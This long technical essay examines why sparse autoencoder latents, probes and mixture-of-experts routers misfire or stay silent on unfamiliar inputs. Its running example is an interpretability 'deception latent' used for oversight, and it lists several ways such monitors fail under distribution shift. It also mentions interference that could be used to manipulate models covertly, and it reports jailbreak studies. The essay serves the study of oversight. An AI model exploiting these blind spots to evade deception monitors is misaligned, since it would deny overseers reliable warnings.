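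Common optimisers such as Adam do not follow the rule exactly. Adam divides each entry of an update by that entry's typical size. If all the training vectors are multiples of (2, 1), plain gradient descent can only add multiples of (2, 1) to the weights. Adam's steps would be closer to multiples of (1, 1), which point partly away from the data. Adam therefore changes the weights in directions the data does not cover, but for reasons unrelated to the concept.

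Many training runs also use weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. If each step shrinks the weights by 3 parts in 100,000, a weight that the training data doesn't affect falls to 74 per cent of its starting value after 10,000 steps and to 5 per cent after 100,000. Unit B's second weight would fall from 5 to 3.7 after 10,000 steps, and B would still fire at (0, 1). After 100,000 steps the weight would be 0.25, and B would no longer fire there.

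Weight decay is an exception to the premise because it favors whichever of A and B ignores directions the training data did not use. This prevents some false activations. But if a model represents deception between software agents along a direction that web text hardly uses, a latent that ignores this direction will miss it. Not every training run uses weight decay, and neither term of the autoencoder loss given earlier shrinks a weight that has no effect on the outputs for the training data.

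A latent that never fires during training is an extreme case. Small changes to its weights leave its output at zero on the training data, so the loss gives no gradient for updating them. Simon and colleagues explain that such a latent is stuck unless something else in the autoencoder changes, such as the vector c that centres the data, or researchers add a term to revive it. Its starting weights then mostly determine its boundary on unfamiliar inputs.

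A fixed boundary can end up in the wrong place if the vectors change. In *Uncovering Layer-Dependent Activation Sparsity Patterns in ReLU Transformers*, Wild and Anderson (2024) followed the ReLU neurons of a six-layer language model through training. In the last layer, about 12 per cent of the neurons were silent on the first batch of 8,192 tokens but active by the end of training. The neurons' own weights were also changing, but Wild and Anderson point out that changes in earlier layers can shift a neuron's output even when its own weights stay the same. Similarly, fine-tuning a model after someone has fitted and labelled a dictionary could change which inputs activate the dictionary's latents.

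### Reasons to expect good behaviour anyway

Even without weight decay, gradient descent tends to find some solutions rather than others, a tendency called its implicit bias. In linear regression with weights that start at zero, it finds the smallest weights that fit the data. In the example with x₂ = 0, it would leave the second weight at zero, as in unit A. Networks with enough weights to memorise their training data still often do well on held-out data, and many researchers think a bias toward simple solutions partly explains this.

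But a preference for small weights can put the boundary in the wrong place. Suppose again that only the deceivers in the sample flatter, and that a passage's deceptiveness, x₁, always equals its flattery, x₂. A latent that should fire when deception exceeds 1 fits the sample with any pair of weights that add up to 1 and a bias of −1. The smallest such pair is (0.5, 0.5). With these weights, a blunt lie with x = (1.6, 0) scores −0.2, so the latent does not fire. An honest but very flattering letter with x = (0, 3) scores 0.5, so it does.

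A better reason for optimism is that networks reuse features. If a new input produces activation vectors close to those covered in training, as the photographs of the Golden Gate Bridge may have done, the gate's behaviour is well determined. A gate should also be better determined if the model uses its feature in many contexts, since each context adds data on a different part of the boundary. This is less reassuring for rare features, which include most of those that would warn of danger.

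D'Amour and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, give evidence against relying on the implicit bias of training. They trained sets of models that differed only in the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the data. The models in a set scored almost the same on held-out data from the training source, but differently on stress tests such as corrupted photographs. They shared a training method, and therefore an implicit bias, but this was not enough to determine their behaviour on the new inputs.

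The seed also affects sparse autoencoders. Zhang and colleagues trained each autoencoder for their synthetic clusters with ten different seeds. The match between a cluster and its best single latent varied substantially from seed to seed, although the general trends stayed the same. They measured this on points from the clusters themselves, where the data should constrain the boundaries most.

### Tests off the data

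Zhang and colleagues also tested boundaries where the autoencoders had no data. For the overlapping clusters, they sampled points from the gaps between clusters and counted an error whenever a region meant for one cluster included one of these points. For comparison, they built regions directly from the clusters' known shapes.

| Share of points from the gaps | Error of the regions built from the clusters | Error of the best trained ReLU autoencoder |
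|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.0142 | 0.0235 |
| 20% | 0.0122 | 0.0240 |
| 80% | 0.0033 | 0.0089 |

Better boundaries existed than the ones training found. Part of the difference in error is unrelated to unfamiliar points, since the built regions were made with knowledge of the clusters and had lower error even when no points came from the gaps. But the autoencoder's error rose from 1.7 to 2.7 times that of the built regions as the gaps were given more weight.

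Most of the unfamiliar points still fell outside the selected regions. When they made up 20 per cent of the total, only about 1 per cent of them fell inside. But the combinations of latents that best excluded them had higher error on the clusters. The error on familiar points rose from 0.0235 to 0.0274, and then to 0.0429 when 80 per cent of the points came from the gaps. On the Imagenette photographs, giving artificial points more weight raised the error of Top-K autoencoders on real pictures from 0.019 to 0.049. On Yelp sentences the increase was small, from 0.170 to 0.178 for ReLU autoencoders.

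The tench experiment tested the opposite, whether latents fire on something new when they should. With tench pictures in the training data, a single Top-K latent picked them out with an F1 of 0.98. Without them, the best combination of Top-K latents reached 0.80. For ReLU autoencoders, F1 fell from 0.87 to 0.74. Leaving out the tench hardly affected the other nine classes, so a researcher who checked only those would not have noticed the drop.

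These scores probably overstate how well the method would detect a truly new danger. Zhang and colleagues found the best combinations using labelled tench pictures, which an overseer facing such a danger would not have. The tench was also new only to the autoencoders. The separate model that turned the pictures into vectors already put tench in a region of its own. Across the Imagenette classes, a linear classifier trained with labels reached an F1 of about 0.998, compared with 0.897 for the best Top-K combinations and 0.752 for the ReLU ones. The comparison is uneven because the classifier was scored on its own training pictures, but it suggests that the vectors contained information the latents did not capture.

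### Gates that choose the best available unit

Because Top-K latents compete with one another, one can switch on when its competitors drop out. Zhang and colleagues give an example with three units, of which the two with the highest scores are active. The input is a single number x, and the scores are

z₁ = 1, z₂ = x + 2, z₃ = −x + 2

At x = 0 the scores are 1, 2 and 2, so unit 1 is off. At x = 2 they are 1, 4 and 0, so it is on. If all the training data lay between −0.9 and 0.9, unit 1 would never fire on them, but it would fire on every input above 1 or below −1, even though its own score is always 1. Top-K can also prevent errors, since a latent with a misleadingly high score stays off if enough others score higher. Whether Top-K gives more false activations than ReLU on unfamiliar inputs therefore depends on the dictionary.

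In most Top-K autoencoders, a latent needs a positive score to fire, so in principle fewer than k latents can fire. The routers in mixture-of-experts models usually pick K experts for every token, however low the scores. Two experts with scores of 8 and 7 get shares of 0.73 and 0.27, and so do two experts with scores of −3 and −4. The shares depend only on the difference between the scores, so they cannot show that no expert fits the token.

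Brogueira, Treviso and Couceiro (2026), in *How Sparse Probability Maps Shape Mixture-of-Experts Routing*, measured how much of its probability a router discards when the model uses only a few experts. They trained language models with a billion parameters in which each token uses 2 of 27 experts per layer. With the standard formula, the router spread its probability over all 27 experts, and the chosen two received only 34 per cent of it on average. The model then scaled their shares up to total 100 per cent.

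Brogueira and colleagues also tried formulas that can give a chosen expert a share of exactly zero. With one of these, normmax, 21 per cent of tokens used a single expert. With another, 1.5-entmax, almost none did, because the router learned scores too close together to trigger the cut-off. All of these formulas drop the second expert only when the first is far enough ahead of it, so a token that suits no expert, and gets similarly low scores from all of them, will still get two. The formulas did help when the researchers took models trained with two experts per token and made them use eight. The standard model's average loss rose by 0.58, which means the probability it gave to the correct next token fell by a factor of about 1.8. With a formula called sparsemax, the loss rose by only 0.02, because most of the extra experts got a share of zero. Forcing a model to use poorly suited experts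 can clearly do harm, although this test changed the number of experts and not the kind of text.

Routers are underdetermined even on their training data, because the loss depends only on the experts that ran. *When Are Experts Misrouted?* (Yoon, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared the router's choice with 32 alternative sets of experts of the same size, for each token in correct solutions to mathematics problems. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, on tokens that were hard to predict, the router's choice was the best of the 33 only 0.8 per cent of the time. It gave the correct token a probability of 40 per cent on average, compared with 61 per cent for the best set. This overstates the problem somewhat, because the best set was picked using knowledge of the correct token. But Yoon and colleagues then retrained only the last layer's router, less than 0.001 per cent of the model, and this was enough to shift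 success rates on competition problems. The router could therefore have made at least some better choices that ordinary training had not found. However, the tokens that were hard to predict were not necessarily unfamiliar.

Few studies directly test routers on shifted data, and the effects they report are modest. *Spend Experts Where You Are Unsure* (2026) reports that, with small add-on experts, the router's scores are more alike on harder or more ambiguous inputs. Accuracy on such inputs was 50.3 per cent when the model always used four experts, and 53.1 per cent when it used more experts where the router's scores were close and fewer elsewhere, averaging four. *Distributionally Robust Mixture-of-Experts Training* (2026) describes a training method meant to make models tolerate bad routing. Replacing each token's best experts with middle-ranked ones raised the loss 4.3 per cent less in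 a model trained this way than in an ordinary model. On 60,000 examples from outside the training data, the experts became more even in quality, but the average loss hardly changed.

The harm from choosing the wrong expert depends on how specialised the experts are. *Robustness of Mixtures of Experts to Feature Noise* (2026) shows mathematically, for a simplified model, that specialised experts can handle noisy inputs better than one large network when the router picks the right expert, but can do worse when noise makes it pick the wrong one.

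Another approach is to give the router a memory. Lyu, Murakami and colleagues (2026), in *Routing by Analogy*, stored the vectors that reached each router on a set of example texts, along with expert scores adjusted to predict those texts better. For each new token, the system finds the most similar stored vector and mixes its adjusted scores with the router's own. This raised average accuracy over six benchmarks by 0.6 to 0.7 percentage points in each of three models. The weight on the stored scores falls with distance, much as in the radial basis function networks that Hein and colleagues recommend as a contrast to ReLU. When no stored vector is similar, the weight is almost zero and the system relies almost entirely on the original router, so the correction is weakest for the least familiar inputs.

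## Why many active features can set off others

A text can activate the wrong latent even when every feature in it is familiar. Interference from one active feature is usually harmless, but the combined interference from many can push an unrelated latent over its threshold.

### Adding up the interference

Suppose an activation vector x contains k active features, each with strength 1 and a direction of length 1. Another latent has weights w, also of length 1, that point along the direction of its own feature, which is absent. Its reading is

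w·x = w·v₁ + w·v₂ + … + w·v_k

Ideally, the reading would be zero. In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) call a term above zero "positive interference", because it inflates the reading, and a term below zero "negative interference".

If the directions are random in d dimensions, each term has a mean of zero and a variance of 1/d. Because the terms have random signs, they partly cancel and their variances add. The reading therefore has a variance of k/d and a standard deviation of √(k/d), and it roughly follows a bell curve when k is large.

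The table applies this to a vector with 1,024 dimensions, 30,000 inactive latents and a threshold of 0.5.

| Active features | Spread of an inactive latent's reading | Inactive latents that fire | Active features missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.14 | about 5 | fewer than 1 |
| 50 | 0.22 | about 350 | fewer than 1 |
| 100 | 0.31 | about 1,600 | about 5 |
| 200 | 0.44 | about 3,900 | about 26 |

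With 20 active features, the threshold is 3.6 standard deviations above zero, and an inactive feature's reading exceeds it about 1.7 times in 10,000. With 200, the threshold is 1.1 standard deviations above zero, and 13 per cent of these readings exceed it. Ten times as many active features produce about 750 times as many false activations. Interference also sometimes pushes an active feature's reading, which would otherwise be 1, below the threshold.

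A higher threshold helps only while few features are active. With a threshold of 0.7 and 20 active features per vector, the gate produces less than one false activation per hundred vectors and misses 1.4 per cent of the features present, so anyone testing it on such vectors would think it excellent. With 200 active features, the same gate produces about 1,700 false activations per vector. Reducing that to five per vector would take a threshold of about 1.6, well above the average reading of a feature that is present.

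The hypothetical deception latent fires on 1 in 100,000 tokens. With a threshold of 0.7 and 20 active features, interference would set it off on about 1 in 3.7 million tokens, so nearly all its activations would be correct. On text with 200 active features, interference would set it off on 1 in 18 tokens.

If the model rescales its vectors to a fixed length before the latent reads them, having more features active causes missed features rather than more false activations. A sum of k nearly perpendicular features has a length of about √k, so rescaling divides every reading by √k. The interference then has the same spread however many features are active, but the reading for each real feature gets smaller as more become active. If the gate from the table had its threshold of 0.5 rescaled to suit 20 active features, then with 200 active it would still let through only about 5 false activations,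 but it would miss about 180 of the 200 features present.

All of this assumes that features have equal strengths and random directions, that their directions are unrelated to which features appear together, and that each latent reads along its own feature's direction. None of these assumptions holds exactly in a trained network.

### How training rearranges interference

On familiar text, training can limit interference much better than random directions would. In the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues, negative interference caused no error when only one feature was active, because the ReLU set the negative reading to zero. A small negative bias pushed weak positive interference below zero, so the ReLU removed that too. The networks also tended to give perpendicular directions to features that often appeared together, and directions that interfered to features that rarely did.

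In the extreme case, two features have opposite directions, v and −v. They share one dimension, and each can be read correctly when it appears alone. If both appear with equal strength, they cancel, and both latents stay at zero. So training may reduce interference in common combinations by moving it to rare ones. An unfamiliar text that combines two features for the first time could then cause more interference than the random calculation predicts.

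A latent's weights can also differ from its feature's direction. Garg and colleagues illustrate this with features for "cat" and "happy". Suppose the features' directions are (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), which are far from perpendicular. A latent for "cat" with weights (1, −0.75) gets 1 from "cat" and 1 × 0.6 − 0.75 × 0.8 = 0 from "happy", so "happy" doesn't interfere with it. But its weights have length 1.25 instead of 1, so it picks up 25 per cent more interference from a typical third feature. Training would favour these weights if "cat" and "happy" often appear together in the training data and the third feature never appears with "cat".

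*Signal in the Noise*, by Gong, Lai and colleagues, reports that interference in real language models is not random. They found pairs of SAE features that interfere strongly despite having unrelated meanings, and these pairs transfer across models. If so, an average based on random directions would understate the risk for some pairs and overstate it for others. Repeated patterns would make false activations easier to predict, but they would also help an attacker. Gong and colleagues say that someone could use the interference to manipulate models covertly.

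Researchers have long suspected that superposition makes networks more vulnerable to adversarial attacks. Interference lets many features affect the output for one feature, so an attacker can change that output by nudging each of them slightly in the harmful direction. Elhage and colleagues tested this on their toy networks in 2022, limiting the change to a tenth of the average input's length. Vulnerability rose more than threefold as superposition formed, and it closely tracked the number of features per dimension. They hesitated to say how much superposition explains such attacks on real networks, because there are other good explanations.

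### How many active features a vector can hold

Interference is a problem for a latent that takes one weighted sum and compares it with a threshold. Another method could search across all the features together for a small set that would produce the vector. This can work even when there are more features than dimensions, but only if few features are active.

Suppose three features in a plane have directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The vector (0.6, 0.8) could come from the third feature alone with strength 1, or from the first two with strengths 0.6 and 0.8. If at most one feature can be active, it must be the third, but if two can be active, both explanations are possible. A method that minimizes total activity would choose the third feature, since 1 is less than 1.4. If the first two were actually active, the method would produce one false activation and miss two real ones.

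Suppose two different combinations of k features produce the same vector. Subtracting one from the other gives a combination of at most 2k directions that adds up to zero. If no 2k directions in the dictionary can cancel like this, each vector can be written as a combination of k or fewer features in at most one way. At most d directions can be linearly independent in d dimensions, so this guarantee requires k to be at most half of d.

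One can picture the vectors that a model normally produces as lying on flat sheets, one for each possible set of k active features. With eight features in three dimensions, two of them active at a time, there are 28 planes. Only vectors on these sheets are allowed. When k is much smaller than d, the sheets have zero volume, so almost every random vector is disallowed. A ReLU latent activates on a half-space, which contains both allowed and disallowed vectors.

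The midpoint between two allowed vectors is usually disallowed. If each has 20 active features and they share none, the midpoint has 40 features at half strength. In the example with a threshold of 0.5, about half of these would not register. An intervention that moves a model's activation vector part of the way towards another can therefore create a state that no text would produce.

Real models probably have a softer limit, with perhaps 80 active features on one token and 120 on another. Real probes also often give noticeable scores on most tokens, whereas in the sheets a probe should pick up only interference when its feature is absent. A real probe might be reading several features at once, or its feature might be weakly present more often than its label suggests.

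Compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering sparse signals from few measurements, gives estimates of how many dimensions recovery takes. For m features, of which k are active, suitable nonlinear methods need a number of dimensions proportional to

k · ln(m/k)

Garg and colleagues prove that if each feature must instead be read with a single weighted sum, to within a fixed error for every combination of k features, the number must grow at least in proportion to

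(k² / ln k) · ln(m/k)

The k² comes from the worst combinations, in which all the interference has the same sign. Keeping the total error below ε then limits each active feature's contribution to about ε/k. Fitting m directions into a space with overlaps no larger than δ takes about ln(m)/δ² dimensions, and substituting ε/k for δ gives k² · ln(m)/ε². This many dimensions is enough, and the lower bound shows that no choice of directions and weights can work with far fewer. Garg and colleagues show that adding a bias and a gate to the weighted sum does not significantly increase the number of features, so the limit applies to ordinary sparse autoencoder latents too.

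*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) considers an example with a million concepts, 100 of them active. Recovering them takes about 920 dimensions with a nonlinear method and about 20,000 with a linear one. A typical model with 4,096 dimensions therefore has more than enough for nonlinear recovery but far too few for linear recovery.

These figures are rough because they set the unknown constants in both formulas to 1. In the researchers' experiments, nonlinear recovery began to work at about twice the number of dimensions the formula gives, which would be about 1,840 here. By that estimate, 4,096 dimensions could be enough to recover just under 250 active features out of a million. If an unfamiliar text activated 500, recovery would generally fail even for someone who knew every feature's direction.

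The figure of 20,000 is also for a guarantee that covers every combination, and typical combinations need less. With random directions, a threshold of 0.5 and 4,096 dimensions, 100 active features out of a million would cause about 690 false activations per vector. About 9,000 dimensions would bring this below one on average. But a low average doesn't rule out bad combinations, which an attacker could search for or a new situation could happen to produce.

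### Withholding combinations of known features

Barin-Pacela and colleagues tested whether existing methods work on new combinations of features. They generated artificial activation vectors from known features with random directions, so they could check every answer. A vector usually had ten active features, each with a random strength between 0 and 1.

The task was to tell whether feature 1 was stronger than 0.5. When feature 1 was active in the training data, the other active features always came from the first half of the list of features. In the test data, they always came from the second half. Every feature appeared in training, but those in the second half appeared only when feature 1 was inactive. A classifier could do well in training by relying partly on features that were often active alongside feature 1, but this shortcut would fail on the test.

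The researchers compared linear probes and several kinds of sparse autoencoder with per-sample sparse coding. A sparse autoencoder's encoder learns one fixed calculation from its training data and applies it to every vector. Per-sample coding replaces the trained encoder with a separate search for each new vector. It keeps the dictionary fixed and looks for the feature strengths that minimise essentially the same loss that an autoencoder is trained on.

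The algorithm they used, FISTA, starts with every strength at zero. In each round, it adjusts all the strengths to rebuild x more accurately, then shrinks each one by a fixed amount and sets the smallest to zero. A feature that looked active in an early round can drop out later, once other features have accounted for its reading. An encoder computes the strengths in a single pass, so it cannot make this correction.

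When the researchers gave FISTA the true dictionary, it was right about feature 1 on about 97 per cent of the withheld combinations, with between 50 and 10,000 features. The vectors therefore contained enough information to identify the feature, so superposition alone does not make new combinations unreadable. But the result depended on knowing every direction, and nobody knows them all for a real model.

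Methods that had to learn from data did worse. With 100 features and at least 1,000 training vectors, a linear probe was right on 68 per cent of the withheld combinations, compared with about 50 per cent for guessing. FISTA with a dictionary learned from the data reached 88 per cent. A classifier that used the latents of a sparse autoencoder did worse than the linear probe, even with 100,000 training vectors.

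Either the dictionary or the encoder of a sparse autoencoder could be at fault. To find out which, Barin-Pacela and colleagues kept each autoencoder's dictionary and replaced its encoder with FISTA. They scored the result by the average correlation between each true feature and the latent that best matched it. The score stayed between about 0.15 and 0.4, while FISTA with its own learned dictionary scored between 0.75 and 0.95. Replacing the encoder did not help much because the dictionary's directions were wrong. They conclude that the dictionary is the main bottleneck.

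The encoder is also part of the problem. In a wider set of comparisons, FISTA consistently did better than the encoders, especially on withheld combinations. Top-K was an exception with 100 features. About 90 per cent of its directions were close to true ones, and its dictionary scored about 0.87 on withheld combinations. This advantage disappeared as the number of features grew.

With 5,000 features, only ten of which were truly active, a ReLU autoencoder activated about 120 latents and a JumpReLU autoencoder about 300. Less than 1 per cent of these activations were correct. A Top-K autoencoder activated the right number of latents, but only 3 per cent of its activations were correct. These percentages partly reflect poor matching, since a latent that points far from every true feature cannot correctly indicate any of them. But an analyst studying a real model would not know that a latent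 was poorly matched and might label it anyway.

The experiments also did not test unusually large numbers of active features, which the interference calculation suggests are important. The withheld combinations had as many active features as the training vectors, so they tested feature 1 only on unfamiliar combinations. The feature directions were random, whereas a trained network might have arranged its directions to reduce interference in common combinations.

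### Solving each vector from scratch

Barin-Pacela and colleagues propose per-sample coding as a remedy. It is attractive for unfamiliar inputs because it does not depend on which features appeared together in the training data, provided the dictionary is good.

Learning a good dictionary gets harder as the number of features grows. At 100 features, the learned directions closely matched the true ones. At 5,000, the average match was a cosine of only about 0.25 (1 would be perfect), and at 10,000 the correlation with the true features was only about 0.3. FISTA still performed about as well on withheld combinations as on familiar ones, but it performed badly on both.

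There are theoretical reasons to think the right dictionary can be identified. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) compares features to words. If a dictionary drops one word but can still describe every situation perfectly, it must use twice as many words for some situation. This would count against the smaller dictionary in a method that looks for short descriptions. However, the sample might not include that situation, and then it would give no reason to prefer the right dictionary.

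The amount of computation FISTA needs also limits its use. An encoder needs one pass per vector, while FISTA typically needs 100 to 300 rounds. In the version Barin-Pacela and colleagues describe, each round multiplies the strengths by a table with one row and one column per latent. A dictionary of 16,384 latents needs a table of about 268 million entries, and one with 34 million latents, like the one researchers have fitted to Claude 3 Sonnet, would need more than a quadrillion. FISTA's running times were similar to those of sparse autoencoders up to about 1,000 latents but rose steeply after that.

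The method can run on real language models. On eight text-classification datasets, FISTA with a dictionary of 16,384 latents for Gemma-2-2B averaged 95.8 per cent, compared with 94.6 for a Top-K autoencoder and 95.6 for a probe on the raw activation vectors. But the test texts came from the same sources as the training texts, and Barin-Pacela and colleagues point out that no public benchmark withholds known combinations of concepts in ordinary language. The small advantage over the autoencoder is therefore weak evidence of how the two methods compare on unfamiliar combinations.

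### Do unfamiliar inputs switch on more latents?

Interference grows with the number of active features, so it matters whether unfamiliar inputs activate more of them. Suresh and colleagues found that their toy GPT-2 model activated nearly 30 per cent more distinct latents on text full of typos. They also tested Llama 3.1 8B, using a sparse autoencoder with 65,536 latents that others had trained on layer 19 with a million chat conversations.

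Adding typos to questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, raised the number of active latents. In case the model had memorised the questions, the test was repeated on a version of the exam written to avoid this. With typos in 75 per cent of words, the number of active latents was up to 10.2 per cent higher, and accuracy fell from 53.7 to 46.3 per cent.

Typos may inflate the count in Llama by adding tokens. Llama has single tokens for many common words, but a misspelled word often splits into several, which gives different latents more opportunities to fire. This could explain part of the rise in Llama, but not the toy model's result, because the toy model read text one character at a time and the typos did not change the length of a word.

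Suresh and colleagues also tested Llama on 9,938 jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model do something it was trained to refuse. About 46 per cent succeeded. Of the 100 latents most correlated with success, an average of 10.2 were active on the last token of a successful prompt and 5.3 on the last token of an unsuccessful one. Some difference was inevitable because the researchers had chosen those latents for their correlation with success. The total number of active latents was also higher for successful prompts, and this comparison avoids both the selection problem and the problem of split words. But the difference was modest, and a detector that used only the count of extra latents classified about 68 per cent of prompts correctly.

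It is harder to tell whether the extra activations come from Llama or from the autoencoder. Suresh and colleagues attribute them to Llama, which they describe as using more concepts than necessary to process unusual inputs. The input may instead move the activation vector off the sheets that the dictionary covers. The autoencoder would then have to build the vector from many poorly fitting directions, even if Llama represented the input with one feature that the dictionary lacks.

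Reconstruction error also rises on shifted inputs, which is one sign of this second possibility. Suresh and colleagues calculate what they call an energy score by combining this error with the strengths of active latents, giving more weight to latents that rarely fire. In the toy model, the average score was 528 on its training stories, 558 on modern poetry and 600 on Shakespeare. A high score flags an input as unusual, but it does not show whether the model or the autoencoder is failing to handle that input. The researchers assume that the autoencoder approximates the model well, but this is least certain on the inputs that give high scores. Autoencoders trained from three other random starting points gave almost the same pattern, so it is not specific to one autoencoder, but all of them could share the same weakness.

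Some evidence does point to the model. Its answers got worse as typos increased, so the typos were clearly disturbing its own processing. Suresh and colleagues also retrained Llama so that its latents on successful jailbreaks moved towards their average strengths on unsuccessful ones. On 1,988 new prompts, the jailbreak success rate fell from 46 to 7 per cent, with almost no loss of accuracy on MMLU and no increase in refusals of harmless requests. The latents must therefore capture something related to the model's behaviour. But the retraining pushed the whole pattern of latents towards that of a refusal, which might have worked even if the extra latents had not helped cause the jailbreaks.

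A more direct test would be to remove only the extra latents' contributions while the model processes a misspelled question, and see whether its accuracy recovers. If it does, the model was probably using them. If nothing changes, they are more likely a product of the autoencoder, or something the model represents but doesn't use.

If the deception latent fires on an honest but badly typed message because the autoencoder decoded the activation vector incorrectly, a dictionary with more accurate directions should prevent it. But if the model itself represents the message as deceptive, even a perfect dictionary would show the feature as active.

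## Why silence on tested inputs does not show that a feature never fires

Researchers can check for problems caused by badly placed boundaries and interference by running the model on a great deal of text and recording when the latent fires. If it fires wrongly, they can correct the label. If it never fires, even a very large sample does not show that it never will, and supports only a much weaker conclusion.

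### What a silent sample establishes

Suppose a latent fires on a fraction r of the tokens in some body of text, and researchers draw n tokens from it independently. The probability that the latent stays silent on all of them is

(1 − r)ⁿ ≈ e^(−rn)

If a latent fires on a fraction r of the tokens from some source, the chance that it is silent on n independently sampled tokens falls to 5 per cent when rn is about 3. So if a latent is silent on n tokens, we can say with 95 per cent confidence that it fires on at most about 3/n of the tokens from that source.

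If a latent never fires in 2 million tested tokens, the upper bound on its firing rate is 1.5 per million tokens. At that rate, it would fire 1.5 million times in a trillion tokens. To lower the bound to one firing per trillion tokens, researchers would have to test three trillion tokens without seeing it fire.

The true firing rate may be far below the upper bound estimated from the sample, or it may be zero, but the sample can't show which. A latent that fires on average once in 10 million tokens has an 82 per cent chance of staying silent on a sample of 2 million. Wu and Hilton (2024) make the same point about rare outputs in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. When an output's probability is well below 1/n, its observed frequency in n samples is almost always zero, so that frequency can't distinguish a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ from one of 10⁻²⁰.

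Even the 3/n bound is often too low, because tokens from the same passage are not independent. A sample of 25,000 passages with 128 tokens each has 3.2 million tokens, which gives a bound of about 1 activation per million tokens. But a latent for a topic tends to fire several times in a passage or not at all, so the number of independent draws is closer to 25,000. If the latent never fires in the sample, that shows only that it fires in fewer than about 1 in 8,300 passages.

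Researchers also usually test more than one latent. Among 1,000 latents that each fire at a rate of exactly 3/n, about 50 would be silent on the sample. A bound that holds for all 1,000 at once, with the same confidence, is about 9.9/n.

A latent for "text about deceiving an overseer", which is narrower than the deception latent, might fire on average once in 50 million tokens of web text. It would not fire at all in 96 per cent of samples of 2 million tokens.

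### When the text changes

The bound also assumes that later text comes from the same source as the sample. Let p(x) be the probability of an input x in the test and q(x) its probability in use. An input here means a token together with all the text before it, since the activation vector depends on both. The rate at which the latent fires in use is the sum of q(x) over the inputs that activate it, and

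Σ q(x) = Σ [q(x)/p(x)] · p(x) ≤ M · Σ p(x)

where M is the largest value of q(x)/p(x). The last sum is the rate in the test, so silence on n test inputs gives a bound of 3M/n in use. If no input becomes more than 1,000 times as common, 2 million silent tokens limit the rate to 1.5 per thousand, compared with 1.5 per million when nothing changes.

Larger shifts make the bound useless. Suppose logs of software agents arranging shipments make up 1 in 10 million tokens of the test source but half of the tokens in use. M is then at least 5 million and the bound is at least 7.5, although no rate can exceed 1. The sample of 2 million tokens probably contained no such log. If some inputs occur in use but never in the test source, M is infinite and more testing on that source doesn't help. If web text contained no agent logs, for example, a latent could fire on every token of those logs and still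 pass any test on web text.

Ratios also grow quickly with the length of a text. If each token in a 20-token passage is twice as likely in the new text as in the old, the ratio for the whole passage is 2²⁰, or about a million.

The bound is tight only if the latent fires on exactly those inputs that become much more common. A latent for bread recipes, for example, might fire no more often on agents' logs than on web text. But this gives little reassurance about features connected with the new situation, such as a feature for deceiving an overseer in a model that has just gained the opportunity to do so.

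### Dead units that were only rare

Researchers can test whether dead units are able to fire by trying to activate them. Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023), in *Neurons in Large Language Models*, studied the ReLU neurons of OPT, a family of open models from Meta. They used more than 20 million tokens of text, including encyclopaedia articles, code, mathematics, legal documents and medical abstracts. In some layers of the largest model, which has 66 billion parameters, over 70 per cent of the neurons never fired on this text. These layers were all in the first half of the network.

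Voita and colleagues suggested that these neurons may either be impossible to activate with any input or respond to patterns too rare to appear in the sample. They didn't settle the question, but other neurons in the same model make the second explanation plausible. They found 5,351 neurons that each detected only a few tokens, usually variants of one word, such as "weather" and "Weather". A neuron like this would look dead if its tokens were missing from the sample. Other neurons fired only at the first few positions of a text, whatever its subject, so they would look dead in any sample of excerpts that left out the openings.

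Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, tried to activate a sample of 1,850 latents listed as dead on Neuronpedia, an online catalogue of latents. The sample came from sparse autoencoders for Gemma-2 2B. Some of these autoencoders take as input the residual stream, the running activation vector that each layer adds to. Others take the output of a layer's MLP, the block of neurons inside that layer.

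A latent that has never fired has no examples to show what activates it, so Gur-Arieh and colleagues used its effect on the model's output to guess what might. They calculated which tokens the latent's direction would make more or less likely if the model converted it directly into a prediction. They also forced the latent on while the model read random prompts, and recorded which tokens' scores changed most. Google's Gemini model then wrote 150 sentences per latent from descriptions based on these tokens. The researchers added 1,450 strings made from the tokens, and counted a latent as revived if any of the 1,600 prompts activated it.

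They report reviving 62 per cent of the residual-stream latents and 9.1 per cent of the MLP ones. They say Neuronpedia's sample was 25,000 sequences of 128 tokens. So most of the residual-stream latents fired at least once in 1,600 targeted prompts after never firing in 3.2 million tokens of ordinary text.

Most of the successful prompts were very short. In 73 per cent of revivals, the marker that opens a text plus one other token was enough to activate the feature. Ordinary samples cover few of these two-token prompts. A sample of 25,000 sequences contains at most 25,000 different tokens directly after an opening marker, while Gemma's vocabulary has about 256,000 tokens.

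Any activation refutes the claim that a latent never fires, but an activation on an opening marker and a stray token is weak evidence about what the latent means. Only 12 per cent of the revived latents fired on a sentence written by Gemini. One of these, described as being about gaming, fired on a line about player agency and branching narratives, and forcing it on made the model write about games. For the rest, the activations might well be false. The latents that stayed silent might need a longer or stranger prompt than any the researchers tried, or there might be no prompt that activates them.

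Some latents really are close to impossible to activate, because their weights point against a large average activation vector. Simon and colleagues derive a formula for the share of latents in an untrained ReLU autoencoder that stay silent on N test vectors:

Φ(−C/γ)

Here γ is the length of the average vector divided by the typical spread around it, and Φ(z) is the probability that a draw from a standard bell curve falls below z. C is roughly the largest deviation, in standard deviations, among N draws, and is 4.26 for 100,000 draws.

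Since C grows with N, the share of "dead" latents depends on how many vectors are tested. With γ = 3, the share is about 7.8 per cent for 100,000 vectors and 3.1 per cent for 100 million, so more than half of the latents that looked dead in the smaller test would fire in the larger one. With γ = 15, roughly the value for AlphaFold3, the share falls only from 39 to 35 per cent. Simon and colleagues also found that real activations sometimes have more extreme values than they would under a bell curve, and these occasionally activate latents that are dead according to the formula.

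### Searching for an activating input

Gradients allow a more systematic search. In *Fluent Dreaming for Language Models*, Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024) start with random prompts of 12 tokens. In each of 300 rounds, their program uses gradients to find replacement tokens likely to raise a chosen neuron's activation. It tries some of these and keeps the prompts that best combine high activation with natural wording.

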